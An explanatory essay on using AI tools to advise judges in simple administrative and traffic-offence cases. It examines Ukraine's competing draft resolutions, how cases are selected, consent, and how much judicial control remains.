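# AI recommendations to judges in simple administrative cases, and the human control that must remain

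## What a simple administrative case is, and what the AI tools do

Courts in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere use artificial intelligence to search case law, summarise case files and, in some places, draft rulings. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe commission, keeps a catalogue of digital tools for the justice system. The catalogue now holds 176 tools, 51 of them new in 2025, according to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). CEPEJ knew of no court process that reaches a decision without human supervision. It remains unsettled how far a tool may go in advising a judge, and what the judge must do personally for the decision to count as the judge's own.

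Simple administrative cases are an obvious place to try such tools. A simple case has few legal questions, mostly undisputed documents and settled law. It can still have serious consequences for the person concerned, who may lose a driving licence or the money for next month's rent.

### Two kinds of case

An administrative dispute begins when a public authority issues an act, refuses a request or fails to answer one, and a person or company challenges this in court. Many countries require the claimant to ask the authority to reconsider first. If that fails, the claimant files a claim within a time limit, names the contested act, and gives reasons and supporting documents. The court checks that the claim was filed in the right court, on time and with any required fee. It then sends the claim to the authority, which answers in writing and hands over its file, and the claimant may reply. In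 a simple case the judge often decides on these papers alone, without a hearing, which lawyers call the written procedure.

The judge reviews whether the authority had the power to act, followed the procedure, got the facts right and applied the correct rule. The judge then either dismisses the claim or annuls the act. After annulling a refusal, the court may order the authority to decide again or, where the law leaves no choice, to grant the request. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, though some countries limit appeals in small cases. A further appeal normally concerns only points of law.

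In an invented case, a resident applies for a housing allowance. The authority refuses because the application came two days late, and she goes to court. If she loses, she goes without help with her rent. The file has 40 pages, one statute applies, and the case law on the deadline is settled. An experienced judge could read everything in about an hour.

In an administrative-offence case, by contrast, the state punishes a person for a minor offence outside the ordinary criminal law, and in some countries a judge imposes the penalty. Typical Ukrainian examples are causing an accident, leaving the scene of one, driving without documents and driving drunk, according to Bernaziuk (2026), *Застосування ШІ під час розгляду окремих категорій справ в судах*, training slides by a judge of Ukraine's Supreme Court on AI in particular categories of case. In Ukraine, fines make up 98.10% of the main penalties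 in such cases, and loss of the licence makes up 98.87% of the additional penalties.

The distinction has legal consequences under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) explains that the article's first paragraph, the right to a fair hearing within a reasonable time before an independent tribunal, covers administrative, civil and criminal proceedings. The second and third paragraphs, which contain the presumption of innocence and the listed rights of the defence, apply only to criminal proceedings. They can apply to a traffic fine even if national law does not class it as criminal, because the European Court of Human Rights also considers the nature of the offence and the penalty. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it treated a fine for careless driving as a criminal matter in this sense. A tool that proposes a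 fine is therefore helping to decide a charge against someone whom the court must presume innocent. In the housing case, nobody is accused of an offence, and the court reviews the conduct of the authority that compiled most of the file from which a tool would work.

Some cases have features of both administrative disputes and offence cases. A driver who contests a police fine is challenging an authority's act, so the case has the form of an administrative dispute, but its subject is punishment. Bernaziuk lists these challenges separately from the offence cases that go directly to a judge.

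Public debate is less careful to separate administrative cases from administrative offences. *Electronic court using AI to be one of key priorities* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, announced an electronic court with AI "for administrative proceedings" and gave an administrative offence as his example. Even Bernaziuk's slides give a yearly load of over 900,000 "administrative cases", then add that one in ten closes because no offence took place or its legal elements were missing, so the figure must refer largely or wholly to offences. Evidence from drink-driving cases is only partly relevant to whether AI would help with housing allowance cases.

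### Language models and retrieval

Much of the older court software follows fixed rules. For example, a clerk enters the date of an application and the length of the deadline, and the program works out whether the application was late. The same input always gives the same result. Peluso Lopes calls such systems deterministic and contrasts them with probabilistic ones, which include the language models behind most of the new tools.

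A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts well how a passage continues. When someone uses the model, it takes all the text supplied, including the instructions, the question and perhaps the case file, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one of the likely candidates, partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same file can therefore produce different texts. After the words "the authority received the application two days", the word "late" is a likely continuation in almost any legal text. Supplying the case file changes the probabilities, often by a great deal, but no step in the procedure compares the finished sentence with the date stamp on the form. CEPEJ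 makes the same point about AI translation, where tools predict words by probability and not by meaning or truth.

A language model's training ends at some date, so last month's amendment to a statute may be missing from it, and even older law is not stored in it as texts it can look up. Most legal tools therefore add retrieval. A search program divides a collection of laws, judgments or case documents into passages and compares each with the question, either by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning. It then gives the question and the closest matches to the model as input for its answer.

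Retrieval is hardly necessary for the resident's 40 pages, since current models can read a whole file of that size. But a body of case law can be too large for that. Ukraine's register of court decisions contains around 120 million documents, according to Verfassungsblog's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine’s Courts* (2024). Retrieval selects a few passages from a collection that large, but the search can miss the judgment that matters, and the model can misstate one that the search found.

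### Five kinds of output

The same technology can give a judge very different things. The table lists five of them in rising order of influence on the decision.

| Output | What it contains | What the judge would get in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Passages from laws, judgments or case documents that match a query | The article that sets the deadline, and six judgments on how to count it |
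| Summary | A shortened account of a document or of the whole file | Half a page on what the resident applied for, why the authority refused and what each side argues |
| Analytical note | A description of the file, deadlines, missing items and relevant case law, with no conclusion | The last day for applying, the date on the authority's stamp, a remark that the file has no proof of when the resident sent the form, and the judgments on late applications |
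| Recommended outcome | A statement of how the judge should decide | "Dismiss the claim, because the application came two days late" |
| Draft decision | A full ruling, with reasons and outcome, that the judge can edit, sign or reject | Four pages that dismiss the resident's claim and lack only a signature |

The tools in each successive row do more of the judge's work. With search results, she still has to read, select, connect the rule to the facts and write, whereas with a draft she can finish the case by signing it.

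The ranking is a rule of thumb. A summary that leaves out the resident's explanation for the delay may affect the result more than a blunt recommendation that the judge reads with suspicion. An analytical note can also come very close to a recommendation without stating a conclusion. If it sets the deadline beside the later stamp and cites only judgments that went against the applicant, it leaves the judge little to write except a ruling against the applicant.

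Official categories are much coarser than these five. CEPEJ put 33 of the 51 tools from 2025 under "decision support", but that category also includes software that summarises texts, extracts particular facts from applications or calculates compensation, so the count does not show how many of the 33 recommend an outcome. Only two tools came under "prediction of litigation outcomes", and one of those, from Bulgaria, also generates draft judicial acts. Many tools are in more than one category, so the eight categories add up to 102 entries. Academic writing also groups different functions together. *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Proceedings* (Zabolotna, 2026), one of the few works specifically about Ukraine's administrative courts, lists modules that analyse evidence, structure case materials or prepare draft decisions as possible additions to the courts' computer system, though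 these would affect the work of the judge in the housing case very differently.

### Why courts want the tools

The usual reason for using AI in these cases is the number of cases courts have to handle. OECD's *Justice*, an overview of AI in court systems, repeatedly mentions growing caseloads and delays, and Peluso Lopes notes that many backlogged cases are low in value and complexity. People with small claims suffer from the wait as much as anyone, and may give up if the proceedings cost more than the allowance they are claiming.

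In slides, Bernaziuk sets out the argument for Ukraine and then criticises it. A judge and court staff spend at least four hours on each of the 900,000 cases, or at least 3.6 million hours a year. The stated aim is to free over one million of those hours, somewhat more than a quarter. The cases are repetitive, and 84.95% end directly in a penalty. Of the files that courts send back, 86.25% go back because the police prepared them badly, and software might catch such defects when a file arrives.

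These numbers support analytical notes better than automatically drafted penalties. A note would be enough to point out a missing signature or an incomplete police record, which requires no view on guilt. The 84.95% figure, however, leaves about 15% of cases that end some other way. If one case in ten closes because there was no offence, a standard draft imposing a fine would be wrong in about 90,000 cases a year. Choosing which cases to include means deciding how repetitive a category must be before a tool may advise in it.

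Ukraine also has too few judges. According to ZN.UA's *Can AI Become Part Of Judicial Reform?*, Hryhorii Usyk, head of the High Council of Justice, which recommends judges for appointment, said far more judges resign than the selection process can replace. The shortage makes a time-saving tool attractive, but it also leaves the remaining judges less time to check the tool's output.

Peluso Lopes accepts the research showing that human judges are prone to bias, but rejects the conclusion some advocates draw from it, that AI would make decisions more consistent. AI systems have their own errors and biases, which are hard to detect, and a single system can repeat an error in far more cases than a single judge could. CEPEJ said in 2026 that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that no evidence yet showed it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. The evidence is lacking partly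 because countries have not set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on AI's effects.

### From court databases to advice

Ukraine began to digitalise its courts in 2018 with a shared system that managed documents and assigned cases to judges without AI. According to Verfassungsblog, the Ministry of Justice launched an AI-enhanced tool called Cassandra in September 2020, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from answers that probation officers enter.

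Within months, on 2 December 2020, the government approved a much more ambitious plan, a national Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence running to 2030. *High Council of Justice continues to submit applications* (2020), a weekly bulletin from the Ukrainian legal-policy centre CPLR, lists among the Concept's aims court decisions in cases "of insignificant complexity", made with the consent of both parties and based on an AI analysis of legislation and case law. Under this wording, a judge could weigh the analysis and rule, or the analysis itself could settle the case. CPLR's experts read it the second way and welcomed the adoption of decisions in minor cases "by AI". They suggested that AI could also draft rulings and give judges tips on the steps they must take.

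In 2021, after the pandemic had added to the courts' burden, Ukraine's High Council of Justice proposed an AI pilot for administrative offences in first-instance courts. The system would automate the handling of matters such as minor traffic and parking violations, speed up the application of the law and help identify problems of legal interpretation. Judicial authorities worked on the idea with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. "Automating the handling" of an offence can mean anything from sorting files to writing the ruling, and this was never settled in a pilot. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 put the plan on hold, along with many other reforms.

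Work resumed with research tools. In 2023 an improved database of Supreme Court decisions used AI to match the legal terms in a submitted document with relevant rulings, which is retrieval in the sense described above. In September 2024 an amendment to the Code of Judicial Ethics allowed judges to use AI if, among other conditions, it does not affect the evaluation of evidence or the decision-making process. Fedorov's announcement at the end of 2025 revived the idea of using AI in offence cases, at first with far-reaching plans for drafting rulings. By July 2026, the draft government resolution *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project* (2026) instead described AI as "an auxiliary informational and analytical tool".

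## Choosing the cases in which a tool may advise

Whichever of these outputs a court adopts, someone has to decide which files the tool will process. Common cases that involve little money can still be hard to decide. Yet when people give the usual answer, "the simple ones", they often mean cases that are common, are unimportant or involve little money.

### What makes a case simple

Selecting cases requires a stricter definition of a simple case, with four features. First, the outcome depends on one legal question, which for the housing allowance is whether the application arrived in time. Second, both sides accept the documents, so nobody claims that the clerk stamped the form a day late. Third, a fixed rule applies, such as "within 30 days", which gives one answer once the court knows the facts. A discretionary rule, such as "the authority may excuse a delay for good reason", does not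 qualify because someone would have to weigh the reason. Fourth, the case law is settled because higher courts have already ruled on whether the day of posting or the day of arrival counts.

How simple a case is to decide is separate from how much harm a wrong ruling would do and whether a later ruling could repair it. A dispute over a small parking fine may be hard to decide because two witnesses disagree about whether a branch hid the sign. A calendar is enough to show that an asylum seeker filed an appeal a day late, but the asylum seeker may be deported as a result.

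Two senior British judges have sorted cases differently. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is head of civil justice in England and Wales, arranged decisions on a spectrum. He put "broadly mechanical" decisions, such as the amount of a pension, at one end and decisions that depend on empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents, at the other. In his lecture *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, sorted cases by what the person could lose. He guessed that taxpayers might let a robot settle a quarrel over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if their liberty, home, children or solvency were at risk.

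The two tests give different results for the housing case. Counting days is mechanical, so the case falls near the machine end of Vos's spectrum. But Briggs's taxpayer wants a judge for this case, because a resident who cannot pay the rent may lose her home.

The table applies all six features to a typical case of four types.

| Feature | Late application | Pension recalculation | Drink-driving with loss of licence | Asylum appeal |
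|---|---|---|---|---|
| One legal question | Yes, unless the applicant asks the authority to excuse the delay | Yes, if only the arithmetic is in dispute | Often not: the result of the test and the way police carried it out are separate questions | No |
| Undisputed documents | Usually | Often, but old employment records may be missing | Only if the driver accepts the test | Rarely, since much depends on whether the court believes the applicant |
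| Fixed rule | Yes for the deadline, no for excuses | Yes | Yes for the alcohol limit, less so for defects in the procedure | No, the court has to assess a future danger |
| Settled case law | Usually | Until the pension law changes | Mostly | Partly, and conditions in the home country change |
| Low stakes | Not for someone who needs the money for rent | Not for someone who lives on the pension | No | No |
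| Reversible | Partly: arrears can make up for the money, but not for an eviction | Mostly, through back payment | Partly: the driver gets the licence back, but perhaps not the job | Often not, once the person has left the country |

Only the late application and the pension come close to passing the first four rows, and both depend on what the claimant argues. In Vos's example, a government office sets the pension amount by using a program to apply a formula to a record. A pension reaches a court only when somebody disputes the result, and the dispute may well concern which years of work count or which version of the statute applies. In a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) said that the government may set a pension with AI, but that the court's final ruling is the person's last chance to challenge that decision.

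Most Ukrainian drink-driving cases end directly in a penalty, which can make them look simpler than they are. The high rate of penalties may mean that the cases are easy, or only that few drivers contest them.

A workable rule would let a tool suggest an outcome only if the case passes the tests for all of the first four features. Stakes and reversibility would then determine how much checking the output needs. The late asylum appeal shows why a court needs both steps, since it passes the first four tests but an error could do severe damage.

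### Who makes the selection

A legislature can allow a tool to advise in a whole category of cases. Everyone can then see in advance which cases qualify, and like cases are treated alike. Ukraine's Code of Administrative Procedure already has a category that looks suitable, the administrative case of "minor complexity". Article 12(6) lists these cases, which include disputes over pensions and other social payments. Courts hear them under a simplified procedure, and the parties generally cannot take them to the Supreme Court. Salo, a Ukrainian administrative judge, writes in a 2022 study of these cases, *Порядок розгляду судом окремих категорій адміністративних справ незначної складності*, that courts as a rule decide them in writing and without notice to the parties.

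The category therefore identifies disputes that can be decided without a hearing or a second appeal. That is some evidence that they are simple, but lawmakers did not draw up the list to choose cases for a language model. If a ministry copied the list into an AI project, the tool would advise in the cases where the parties have the fewest opportunities to catch its mistakes, because they have no hearing at which to object and usually cannot appeal to the Supreme Court.

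A judge who has seen the file can select cases more precisely. Ukrainian judges already make a similar choice when they decide whether to use the simplified procedure and whether to hold a hearing or rule on the papers, a discretion Salo examines in a 2023 article. But this takes time, because the judge has to read the resident's file to know that it contains no excuse for the delay, and after reading 40 pages she has little use for a summary. Judges would also select differently, so two neighbours with identical claims might get different treatment.

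Software can sort thousands of files without that drawback, but it will miss some hard cases. Suppose that 1,000 late-application cases arrive, and that in 100 of them the applicant gives a reason for the delay that a judge must weigh. A program that identifies 80 of those 100 leaves 920 cases on the track, of which 20 are hard. About one case in 46 would then be hard, or about one a week at nine decisions per working day, the Brazilian average that Briggs cites from a December 2025 study. A better program would make hard cases even rarer, so the judge would have less reason to expect one.

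Statutory limits, software screening and the judge's discretion work better in combination. The statute can define which cases are eligible, software can remove files with obvious complications, and the judge can exclude any of the remaining cases. Software should not be allowed to add a case that the statute leaves out.

### Whether silence can count as consent

The choice of cases can also depend on whether the person concerned agrees to the use of the tool, as it did in Ukraine's first plan. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *Artificial intelligence and automated case consideration* (2026), a news report on a speech by Judge Bernaziuk, describes an experiment that the Ministry of Digital Transformation initiated in December 2025. The experiment covered offences under Articles 124, 126 and 130 of the Code of Administrative Offences, among others. AI could automatically draft the ruling if the accused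 did not object.

Such a rule treats silence as agreement, but people stay silent for many reasons. A driver may have changed phones and never seen the message, or may have taken it for a routine notice. Some drivers will expect an objection to annoy the court. The court cannot tell these drivers from one who understood the offer and was content with it.

By contrast, under paragraph 19 of the July 2026 draft *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project*, someone who ignores a notification, or does not use the government's Diia portal at all, has not admitted guilt, waived the right to a defence, or agreed to a ruling in their absence or to any outcome. Paragraph 17 allows the notification to explain this. The draft does not require consent to the analytical note, which is defensible for a note that contains no conclusion, provided that the driver learns about it.

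In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture given in Sydney, Vos (2026) requires "freely and fully informed consent" before a machine decides a case. He was speaking of machine-made decisions, but a draft ruling that needs only a signature is close enough to one for the same standard to make sense. In practice, the person would have to know what the tool produces, agree by a positive act rather than by silence, and lose nothing by refusing.

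The last condition, consent, is the hardest to meet. Vos expects that courts will at first use such programs only with the parties' agreement, and that this acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" because the machine is faster and cheaper. If the machine route takes a week and the human route a year, a resident who is behind with her rent hardly has a choice. Consent between businesses is easier to accept. Vos describes a scheme that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a ceiling of either $25,000 or $50,000. An AI arbitrator drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it. Both sides have agreed to the method, and neither is accusing the other of an offence on behalf of the state.

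Consent does not make a case simple. A driver may agree to an AI draft because he does not know that the police tested him incorrectly. A case should therefore pass the test of simplicity first, and the more intrusive outputs should then also require consent.

### Paragraphs 9–11 of the Ukrainian draft

The July draft selects cases first by statute and then by software. It lists offences under five provisions of the Code of Administrative Offences. Article 122-4 covers leaving the scene of an accident, Article 124 covers causing one, and Article 130 covers driving while drunk or otherwise intoxicated. Article 126 covers driving during a temporary ban (part three) and repeatedly driving without the right to drive (part five). Besides the usual fine, a drunk driver normally loses their licence, and repeat offenders under Article 126 can lose theirs for years. The list therefore includes minor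 collisions as well as offences whose penalties can lead to people losing their jobs.

Once a court has registered a file, paragraph 9 allows the software to carry out a "technical identification" of suitable material. This does not count as a procedural decision and does not affect which judge hears the case. Paragraph 10 contains six criteria:

- the file concerns one of the listed offences;
- it is in the courts' computer system, in electronic form or as scans that the software can process;
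- it has enough identifying data to match the documents to one another;
- the software can read the text well enough to prepare a note;
- the time limit for imposing a penalty has not run out;
- the processing stays within technical tasks, such as checking required details and finding case law, and does not involve assessing evidence.

Under paragraph 11, a file that fails goes to the judge without a note, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

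None of the six criteria tests whether the case is simple. A neatly typed file qualifies even if the driver disputes every step of the breath test, while a file with a complete but illegible confession is excluded. The last criterion concerns only what the software may do, not the file. The time-limit criterion even excludes some of the easiest questions, since a court needs only two dates to establish that the time for a penalty has passed.

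This design can reasonably be defended. The note contains no view on guilt or penalty, so the selection has to find files that the software can read, not cases in which such a view would be safe. The July draft's stated aim is to check whether the technology is feasible, accurate, safe and useful, and legible files are a sensible place to start a technical trial of that kind. The ministry's own draft procedure, a separate text, was instead meant to optimise the handling of offence cases and make the courts more efficient.

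The defence of paragraphs 9–11 has two limits. First, handwriting is harder for software to read than print, and the handwritten page in a traffic file may well be the driver's own explanation. Paragraph 10 requires text recognition good enough for a note "in accordance with the technical requirements", so the result depends on how those requirements treat a file in which the police report is clear and the driver's page is not. If they require only an average level of recognition across the file, the note may describe the accusation and omit the driver's answer to it. Second, if the notes prove accurate in the tool's trial and a ministry proposes adding recommended penalties, paragraphs 9–11 would still admit the same files, even though a contested breath test would then matter a great deal. Any expansion of what the tool produces needs a new selection rule, built on the four features of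 simplicity.

### The argument over AI in simple cases

Several judges favour going further than notes. *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith of the High Court in London told a conference there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, and gave traffic and parking disputes as examples. In his Edinburgh lecture, Vos predicted that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, faster and at much lower cost. In Sydney, he pointed out that people already accept machine decisions, such as those of eBay, which resolves 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. The comparison is weak for administrative cases because a disappointed eBay buyer can still go to court, whereas the resident in an administrative case is already there.

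Briggs makes a better argument from cost, although he is warier of the result. AI now lets people without lawyers draft passable claims for almost nothing, and he expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized cases. Summaries and research tools would speed up the human process, but he thinks far too little to cope. When a court chooses, it should consider that, if he is right, restricting itself to analytical notes gives up most of the saving that made AI attractive.

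Supporters also expect more consistent rulings. Vos relayed an account by Zhiyu Li, a law scholar at Durham University, of how AI helps Chinese judges handle large caseloads and produce consistent judgments in comparable cases. But cases that look comparable on paper can differ in ways that matter. Suppose two applications each arrive two days late, and one applicant spent those days in hospital. A tool that overlooks the hospital letter will recommend the same outcome for both, and one of those recommendations will be wrong.

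The main fairness objection is that such a scheme creates two tiers of justice, in which judges give large claims their full attention but work from a machine's suggestion on small ones. In administrative courts, the small claims come largely from benefit claimants, pensioners and motorists. Ukraine has already had a similar dispute without any AI. In June 2024, the Constitutional Court of Ukraine (2024) received a complaint against the rules on cases of minor complexity, including the bar on taking them to the Supreme Court. The complainant relied, among other things, on the constitutional guarantees of equality and social protection.

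Vos answers that delay and expense also make justice unequal. The public now expects courts to serve not only the wealthy but also the least privileged, for whom a cheap, quick ruling may be worth more than a careful one years later. This is a serious reply, since the resident needs money for rent now. But Vos also concedes that courts with large numbers of cases may be pressed to adopt machine decisions without "adequate regard" to whether they suit the type of case. Ukraine, with its heavy caseload and shortage of judges, is in that position. Part of the unfairness would disappear if courts selected cases by simplicity and ignored value, so that a bank's late filing went on the same track as the resident's. Schemes limited to small sums or minor offences do not do this.

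Another objection is that some complexity stays hidden until someone looks for it. The resident may not know that the hospital letter matters, and may mention it only in passing. A judge who works through the file might ask her about it, but a judge who reviews a finished draft has less reason to. Briggs asks how well judges would keep their skills if they became reviewers of a machine's work, and many judges first acquire those skills on simple cases. Vos suggests that an appeal to a human judge would add to public confidence in machine decisions on matters like pensions. An appeal helps people who notice the error and have the energy to challenge it, but it does much less for someone who never learned that her excuse counted.

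Finally, Vos regards the right to a human judge as so deeply entrenched, in administrative cases as in criminal ones, that only legislation could change it. Defenders of advisory tools reply that the right remains intact because a judge still signs the decision. Vos and Briggs both doubt that a signature is enough. Vos expects that a judge who faces 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Simple cases are the most likely to arrive in such numbers. Marc Clément, a French administrative judge whose views Vos reported in 2024, made the same point about pensions, benefits and immigration, arguing that where a rule demands a human decision, an official can satisfy it by signing a list prepared by a machine.

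Most of this debate consists of predictions. Briggs calls his view of public opinion a guess, and Vos acknowledged in Sydney that most countries have not built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias. Supporters have shown that courts need to save time, but not that a tool can recognise a simple case.

### When a case proves difficult

No selection method will be right every time, so it must be possible to withdraw a case. Paragraph 12 of the July draft requires the State Judicial Administration to suspend processing across the whole system if systematic technical faults, a security incident or a data-protection breach put the parties' rights at risk. The draft has no rule for withdrawing a single difficult case, but it hardly needs one, because the ordinary procedure applies throughout and the judge can ignore the tool's note without giving reasons.

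A court that uses recommendations or draft rulings needs a rule for removing cases from the track. A case should leave when it loses any of the four features that qualified it, which happens when a party disputes a document or a fact, a second legal question appears, the answer depends on discretion, or a new statute or judgment unsettles the law. It should also leave if a document that could change the result is missing. Either party should be able to request removal, and the judge should be able to remove a case on doubt alone, without having to prove that the tool was wrong.

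Removing a case must also be easy. If judges have to write a justification for every case they remove, but not for those they keep, they will keep too many. The court has to give judges back the time that the tool was supposed to save, because a judge with ten minutes for each file cannot handle one of them as a full case. The person concerned should not lose a place in the queue or miss a deadline because a case was removed. Paragraph 10 of the Ukrainian draft contains a useful rule that technical processing may not be a ground for postponing a case or extending any time limit.

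The housing case might stop being simple on page 31, where the resident mentions that she was in hospital when the deadline passed. Until then, the case had one question and a fixed rule. Now the judge must decide whether illness excuses a delay of two days, and perhaps whether the authority should have asked her about it. The judge sets aside the recommendation to dismiss the claim, asks for the hospital record and gives the authority a chance to reply.

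## Deciding what the tool may give the judge

After deciding which cases a tool may process, a court must decide how close the tool's output may come to a ruling. Two Ukrainian drafts differ on this for the same list of traffic offences. In one, the judge receives a ruling to sign, while in the other the judge receives a note that cannot include a conclusion.

### A ruling ready for signature

When Fedorov announced the electronic court in December 2025, he promised that people would settle an offence case online "in just a few clicks, if they agree with the decision", Interfax-Ukraine reported. He compared the idea to the European accident form, on which two drivers record a minor collision themselves. This comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because the accident form does not punish anyone.

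Within weeks there was a draft resolution, which Bernaziuk had on the programme of a training session for local judges on 30 January 2026. The digital ministry later listed it among its public consultations for June (*Інформація Міністерства цифрової трансформації України про заплановані у червні 2026 року консультації*, 2026). In the explanatory note (Міністерство цифрової трансформації України, 2026), the ministry predicted a positive effect on both individuals and judges, and gave the same reason for each, efficiency, in the same words.

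The ministry's draft procedure has five steps:

1. The court registers the police file, and software reads it and checks that it qualifies.
2. The tool writes a full draft ruling, based on the law and on rulings in similar cases from the national register.
3. The accused person receives a message in the government's Diia app with the "likely outcome", which is either guilt and a type of penalty or closure of the case because there was no offence.
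4. The person has five days to sign a statement that waives objections to this outcome. If no statement arrives, the case follows the ordinary procedure, so in this text, unlike in news accounts of the plan, silence does not count as agreement.
5. The judge has five days to sign the draft or reject it. A rejected case also goes back to the ordinary procedure.

The judge sees the file last, after the tool has proposed a penalty and the driver has accepted it. If she doubts the breath test, she has to reopen a case that everyone else regards as finished. She can accept or reject the draft, but the procedure doesn't let her edit it. If she agrees that the driver is guilty but would choose a different penalty, she has to reject the whole text.

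Rejecting a draft also takes more effort than signing it, because only a rejection requires a written reason. Writing one takes a minute, which matters little in a single case but adds up over fifty. The ministry would also set up a council, chaired by one of its deputy ministers, to monitor the tool. One of the council's tasks would be to avoid the "groundless" rejection of drafts, but it would have no task of looking for drafts that judges signed too readily.

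The tool would rely largely on earlier rulings and the penalties in them. Under the ministry's draft resolution, the National Police would supply anonymised records of these offences from 2022 to 2024 to set the algorithm's parameters. The police would therefore provide part of the data behind the verdicts proposed in cases where they are the accuser. If judges in those years tended to accept police reports without much scrutiny, the tool would probably propose verdicts that do the same.

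There is still a case for the plan, because the driver has to agree actively, the judge can refuse for any reason she gives in writing, and the tool may propose closing the case. A driver who admits everything and wants the matter over would also benefit from a ruling within ten days. Bernaziuk has been open to the idea without endorsing it. At a round table in March, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *AI in justice* (2026), he offered it as an example of innovation, called the sceptics' arguments about privacy and judicial independence valid, and said that the courts would have to adapt anyway. By July, he was writing in training slides that the model could speed up mass cases but needed especially strict guarantees, beginning with judicial control that is real, not merely formal. The draft does little to secure that control and relies mostly on the judge's own conscience.

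### A note with no conclusion

The July draft, *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project*, gives the tool a much smaller role. Under paragraph 1, the technology may not assess evidence instead of the judge, establish guilt or determine a penalty. Paragraph 3 defines the tool's output, the "informational and analytical note", as internal material for the judge that may not be treated as evidence, a procedural document or a draft decision.

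Under paragraphs 5 and 13, the tool may structure the file and prepare a note with a concise description of the materials, a list of the documents, a check of mandatory details such as dates and signatures, the legal time limits, references to relevant case law and warnings about technical inconsistencies. Paragraph 14 excludes a conclusion on guilt, the type or amount of a penalty, a prediction of the outcome, and the operative part of the ruling, which states what the court orders.

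For driving under the influence, paragraph 14 is even stricter. Suppose a breath test is recorded as taking place ten minutes before the police stopped the car. The note may give both times and state that they are inconsistent, but not that the test is unreliable or that the judge should close the case. The judge has to draw that inference herself, and she might not if she is in a hurry.

Paragraph 22 lets the judge ignore the note without giving reasons, which removes the pressure to follow it that the ministry's text creates. She must examine the file and assess the evidence whether or not she uses the note.

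These limits reduce the time the tool can save. Under paragraph 14, the judge may use the note only after checking its content against the file. A judge who does this properly will have read most of the file, so the note saves her little reading. It can save her from searching for case law and counting deadlines, and it may point out a defect she would have missed. That is useful, but it probably saves far less than the quarter of working time that supporters of AI in Ukraine's offence cases hope to free.

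### What became of the Ukrainian plans

The ministry may have retreated from AI-written rulings to notes after its first draft was criticised, but nobody has shown that it did. In his slides of 16 July, Bernaziuk presented the two drafts one after the other and did not describe either as a replacement. He linked the ministry's draft to the ministry's website, and the July draft to Constitutionalist, a legal site that also published a text of his own, *Draft Regulation on Responsible AI Use by Supreme Court Staff* (Bernaziuk, 2026). The July draft opens by endorsing a proposal of the ministry, so it could be an official revision, but it could equally be a counter-proposal that somebody wrote in the form of a government resolution.

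Their timetables differ too. The July draft sets the pilot for 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, in local courts that the State Judicial Administration would choose with the agreement of the High Council of Justice. The ministry's experiment would last two years and start only after an official notice that the technology is ready.

It remains unclear whether the government adopted either text. In early June, Bernaziuk was still discussing what would follow "if" the experiment went ahead, and questions about its constitutionality, AI errors and privacy were unresolved. The published July draft has blanks for the resolution's date and number. *У ВС нагадали, що судді не можуть перекласти на ШІ, та поскаржилися на «вигадані» позови* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026) covers a conference held almost two months after the planned start, where Ukraine's Supreme Court judges discussed AI. The speakers insisted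 that judges may not leave the assessment of evidence, the reasoning or the outcome to AI. The article does not mention a pilot, which suggests, but does not prove, that none had begun.

The ministry has also planned a language model that would help write rulings. *У Мінцифри розробляють ШІ, який допомагатиме формувати проєкти судових рішень*, a report by the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, describes it as one of several small, specialized models that the ministry wants to develop alongside a national language model. Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, argued that small models fit the needs of a field better and use computing power more efficiently. It is not known whether the ministry has built or tested the court model.

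AI drafting remains an official aim in Ukraine. The High Council of Justice's strategy for 2026–2030, adopted on 13 August and quoted in Bernaziuk's slides from September 2026, foresees using AI to prepare draft documents "without replacing judicial discretion". The 2025 concept for the courts' computer system lists generating draft procedural documents and even recommending how to examine a case. Yet the Supreme Court has forbidden its own staff since December 2025 to create draft rulings or any other procedural document automatically. Ukraine's judicial bodies have therefore not agreed on a limit. The word "documents" obscures part of the disagreement because it covers both a letter asking for a missing page and a ruling that takes away a licence.

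### What courts elsewhere receive

The least intrusive tools only make files usable. In the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, often by hand. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against formal rules. Ukraine's July draft leaves out files that software reads badly, while the Ninth Circuit uses similar technology to include handwritten ones. A misread "not" can still reverse what an applicant meant, so the original has to stay beside the transcript.

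Other tools summarize text. Ukraine's High Council of Justice ran a three-month pilot in which AI collected new disciplinary decisions every day, extracted the facts, the grounds and the penalty, and wrote a short initial summary. The decisions were published, so anyone can compare them with the summaries. Summarizing the file of a pending case is riskier, because usually only the judge and the parties can tell what the summary left out.

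The kind of output a general assistant gives depends on what the judge types. Judges in the UK's immigration tribunals use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can list the dates in an asylum file or propose what to do with the appeal. Buying the software for the first use does not prevent the second, so a court has to give judges rules about what they may ask for. With a product made for courts, such as Learned Hand, which Los Angeles is piloting, the court and the supplier can agree in advance which outputs to allow.

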